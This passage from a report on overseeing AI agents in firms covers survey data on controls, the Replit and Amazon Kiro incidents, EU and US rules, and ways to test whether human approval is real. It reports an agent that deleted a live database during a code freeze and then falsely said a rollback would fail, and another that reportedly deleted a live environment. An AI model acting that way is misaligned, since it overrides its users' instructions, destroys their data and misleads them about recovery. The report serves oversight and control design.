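However, that calculation assumes random samples, and VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of volunteers. Other answers changed implausibly fast. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share who fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July. Machine Learning Times put the June share at about one in twenty. Large companies rarely change their testing software or their minds so quickly, so more likely different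 kinds of people answered each month.

VentureBeat checked one such difference. The August sample had more respondents with the final say over AI purchases, but even among them the share fell from 88% to 61%. The larger number of these buyers therefore doesn't explain the fall, though the two groups of buyers could still have differed in other ways.

The June survey makes the trend look weaker still. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports 66% from 157 respondents. If that share, like August's, leaves out firms without agents, the three monthly figures are 66%, 75% and 56%, and the fall from June to August could easily be due to chance. If it includes them, the comparable August figure is 47%, which would be a clearer fall.

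#### KPMG's high-risk bans

In a KPMG survey, 49% of firms said they bar AI from deciding alone in defined high-risk scenarios, compared with 43% in an earlier survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive. KPMG's spring survey had 204 respondents. If the surveys behind these two figures had about 200 each, chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more nearly a quarter of the time. The increase may be real, but these figures don't establish it.

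Some of KPMG's larger changes may not reflect changes in company policy. KPMG (2025) lists four precautions that firms were taking with agents, such as denying them access to sensitive data without human oversight. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, all four became more common, by 16 to 19 percentage points each. CIO Dive puts the third-quarter sample at 130, and if the previous sample was similar, chance alone would rarely move even one answer that far. But four different policies are unlikely to spread at about the same rate in three months. Respondents may have ticked more boxes in general, or a more cautious group may have answered.

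The trend towards human checking looks more solid over a longer period. KPMG reports that 63% of firms required people to validate agents' outputs in early 2026, up from 22% a year before. In the spring, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that 52% had a more specific arrangement, in which a person validates the output but doesn't oversee each action. This is a sensible way to check a draft report, but it offers less protection when the agent sends e-mails or changes records along the way, because those actions take effect before anyone reads the result. A third of the firms in the spring survey also said that staff overrode AI case by case, without formal criteria.

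#### EY's 41% and 6%

EY counted an organisation among the 6% with full controls only if it had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of its agents. A firm that closely monitored its ten riskiest agents but not 50 others that summarise meetings would not qualify, so subtracting the 6% from the share of organisations that let agents make material decisions doesn't give the share of reckless firms. Still, at least 35% of organisations let agents make material decisions without full controls, even if all of the 6% also let agents make them.

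Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and sign contracts at 19%. Only 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Nearly all respondents, 99%, reported at least one problem or near miss in the previous year that needed intervention, but EY didn't ask how serious it was, so the figure doesn't show how dangerous agents are.

EY also found that 77% of organisations with full controls had stopped every incorrect action they knew of before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. About 105 respondents had full controls, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap. Organisations that monitor their agents poorly miss some incorrect actions, which inflates the 62% figure. But the gap may be overstated if managers who describe their controls generously describe their results generously too.

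In September, EY (2026) concluded from a survey of senior AI executives that firms were adopting autonomous AI faster than they were building oversight. EconoTimes also reports an American poll of 202 AI decision-makers at large public companies, in which 49% of those using agents said they had not tailored their governance rules to agents.

### Replit's deleted database

A well-known case from July 2025 shows how an agent can get past a rule. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an American software company. After about a week, he declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

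When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent answered that a rollback would not work in this case. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

In another reply, the agent wrote that it had panicked, and many news reports quoted this as an explanation. The reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer from the conversation and may have no access to what led to the command.

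Lemkin's approval rule was clear, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, make it easier to restore a backup, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without touching the code. Two of these changes blocked dangerous actions outright and the other made damage easier to undo, all without requiring users to approve more actions.

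The account comes from one customer and the company's chief executive, who agreed on the main facts. Lemkin was working with the agent when the damage happened, so he was unusually well placed to notice it.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon and the press disagree about whether AI caused the company's outages. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in an interruption in December 2025. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected a tool that customers in part of mainland China use to track their cloud spending. The agent had reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. According to the newspaper, engineers had let it do this without a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally have required.

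Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes the setting, and that the company had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true. The agent may have made a bad choice, and its permissions let it act on that choice. A human engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment too, but most would have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a small fault. When a firm gives employees broad permissions, it relies on them to be cautious. An agent may not be as cautious, so permissions that employees have used safely for years may be too broad for it.

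In March the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon note about a series of problems, including outages of the shopping site. According to the report, the note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon disputed the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI.

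Outsiders can't settle the question without the logs. If the sign-off rule works as the newspaper described, its value will depend on how many changes each senior engineer has to read. At the software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI, human review fell because the amount of code grew much faster than the number of reviewers.

Failures that get past automated tests are apparently common. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of firms that test before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within a year. A survey by Sinch, a communications company, found that 74% of large firms had withdrawn a customer-facing agent at some point, according to University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The rate was 81% among firms with the most mature governance, perhaps because they were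 more likely to notice failures.

### How agents differ from bots and trading algorithms

An agent with access to e-mail, files and a payment system can combine them in ways nobody listed beforehand. If asked to clear a backlog of disputed invoices, it might pay them all, or it might write to each supplier and offer a discount. Older automated systems had a narrower range of actions. An RPA bot that enters invoices can put a number in the wrong box, but it can't e-mail the supplier unless it was programmed to. Knight's faulty router could send millions of orders, but it could only send orders.

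Splitting the work among several agents doesn't remove this problem. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No agent can move money on its own, but the chain can, so the firm needs to set limits for the whole system.

An agent's behaviour also varies. A bot treats the same invoice the same way every time, so one test shows what it will do, but an agent may get the invoice wrong once in 200 runs. A single test would miss that fault 99.5% of the time, and even 200 tests would miss it more than a third of the time. The supplier can also replace the underlying model. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked well with the old one, and that one team therefore kept older models running alongside the updates.

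A bot's errors are often obvious, such as a total in the discount column, but an agent's errors tend to look like competent work because the model that makes the mistake also writes the explanation. If an agent matches a payment to the wrong contract, it may cite the contract number and explain why the terms fit. A reviewer who reads only the explanation is unlikely to notice the error, and would do better to open the contract.

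Many of the older controls still apply, with some changes:

| Control | Use with an agent |
|---|---|
| Cap on payments or orders | Works as before if the payment system enforces it, but not if it is only an instruction to the agent |
| Limited access | Matters more, because the firm can't list every action in advance |
| Kill switch | Must also revoke the agent's passwords and stop any other agents it has started |
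| Tests before release | The firm must run each case many times and repeat the tests when the model changes |
| Approval of each release | Expires sooner, since a new model or tool can change the agent's behaviour |
| Handling by exception | Weaker, because the agent may not recognise an unusual case as unusual |

Firms that build many agents on one internal platform can enforce some of these controls for all of them. BNY, an American bank, has 20,000 employees building agents on its platform. Hsu and colleagues propose that such a platform should set a ceiling on what any agent can do and enforce it in software. But a mistake in the platform affects every agent. If a standard set of permissions is too broad, thousands of agents may have the same weakness, much as every lender using Freddie Mac's software changed its standards when the software's model changed.

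### What the law requires

The law sets some parts of a firm's approval rule. In the European Union, using an agent to choose the price or timing of share orders counts as algorithmic trading, so a regulation called RTS 6 requires approval before the agent is released and checks on its orders.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. One exception is where the person has explicitly consented, but the firm must still let them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A firm therefore can't assume that Article 22 stops applying once it adds a clerk who follows the score.

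Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring staff and judging people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary invoice processing. Suppliers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, firms that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

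Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

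American banking regulators have left more to the firms. Their April 2026 guidance on how banks should manage model risk, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks' other obligations still apply, so a bank remains responsible if an agent makes an unlawful payment. But the guidance gives examiners no common standard for judging how much freedom an agent should have. Hsu and colleagues, including a former head of the agency that supervises national banks, worry that a serious accident would lead regulators to impose crude rules in a hurry.

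### Measuring whether approval is real

Hsu and colleagues propose giving each agent a profile that states how independently it works, where the firm may use it, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. A firm could report these facts itself, test them, or have an outsider test them. If the policy allows an agent only to read a database but the agent's password also lets it write, the profile would record the conflict. A check like this might have caught the overly broad permissions that Amazon blamed.

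The profile ranks agents' independence in five tiers, T0 to T4. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 the agent acts without approval, but software blocks any action outside its limits, and the agent must have a tested way to stop safely.

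Unusually, an agent's tier on this scale depends on how people supervise it in practice, not on its settings. If the approval log shows that people accept the agent's proposals by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even though the software requires approval each time. Under this rule, neither the foreclosure signers' signatures nor Cigna's bulk denials would have counted as human approval. Hsu and colleagues add that a T4 agent with well-tested limits may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

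They suggest several ways to tell whether approval is real, each of which has a weakness:

| Measure | Sign of nominal approval | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to approve | Most approvals take a second or two | A reviewer may leave the request open while doing something else |
| Edit rate | Reviewers almost never change anything | The agent's proposals may need no changes |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers almost never refuse | The agent may almost never be wrong |
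| Planted errors | Reviewers approve most of them | Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests |

Very short review times are the most informative of the first three measures, because nobody can read a loan file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times are much weaker evidence of careful review. Edit and rejection rates, like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. Setting a target for the rejection rate would be even worse, since staff could meet it by rejecting good proposals.

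A firm can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting errors, as is done with airport screeners, provided it intercepts any that the reviewer approves. It needs to plant a fair number. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the reviewer catches 18 of 30, the range is about 42% to 75%, which may be too wide to show whether review is worth its cost. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer who always spots an extra zero may still miss a payment matched to the wrong contract.

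A firm can get a second estimate of a reviewer's catch rate by having someone else recheck a random sample of approved actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, and the reviewer corrects 20 and approves 980. A colleague rechecks 200 of the approved payments and finds six errors, or 3%. That implies about 29 errors among all 980, so the reviewer caught 20 out of roughly 49, or about 41%. This method uses the agent's real mistakes and needs no deception, but it works only if the second person catches what the first one missed. Citibank's reviewers shared the same misunderstanding, so they did not catch each other's error.
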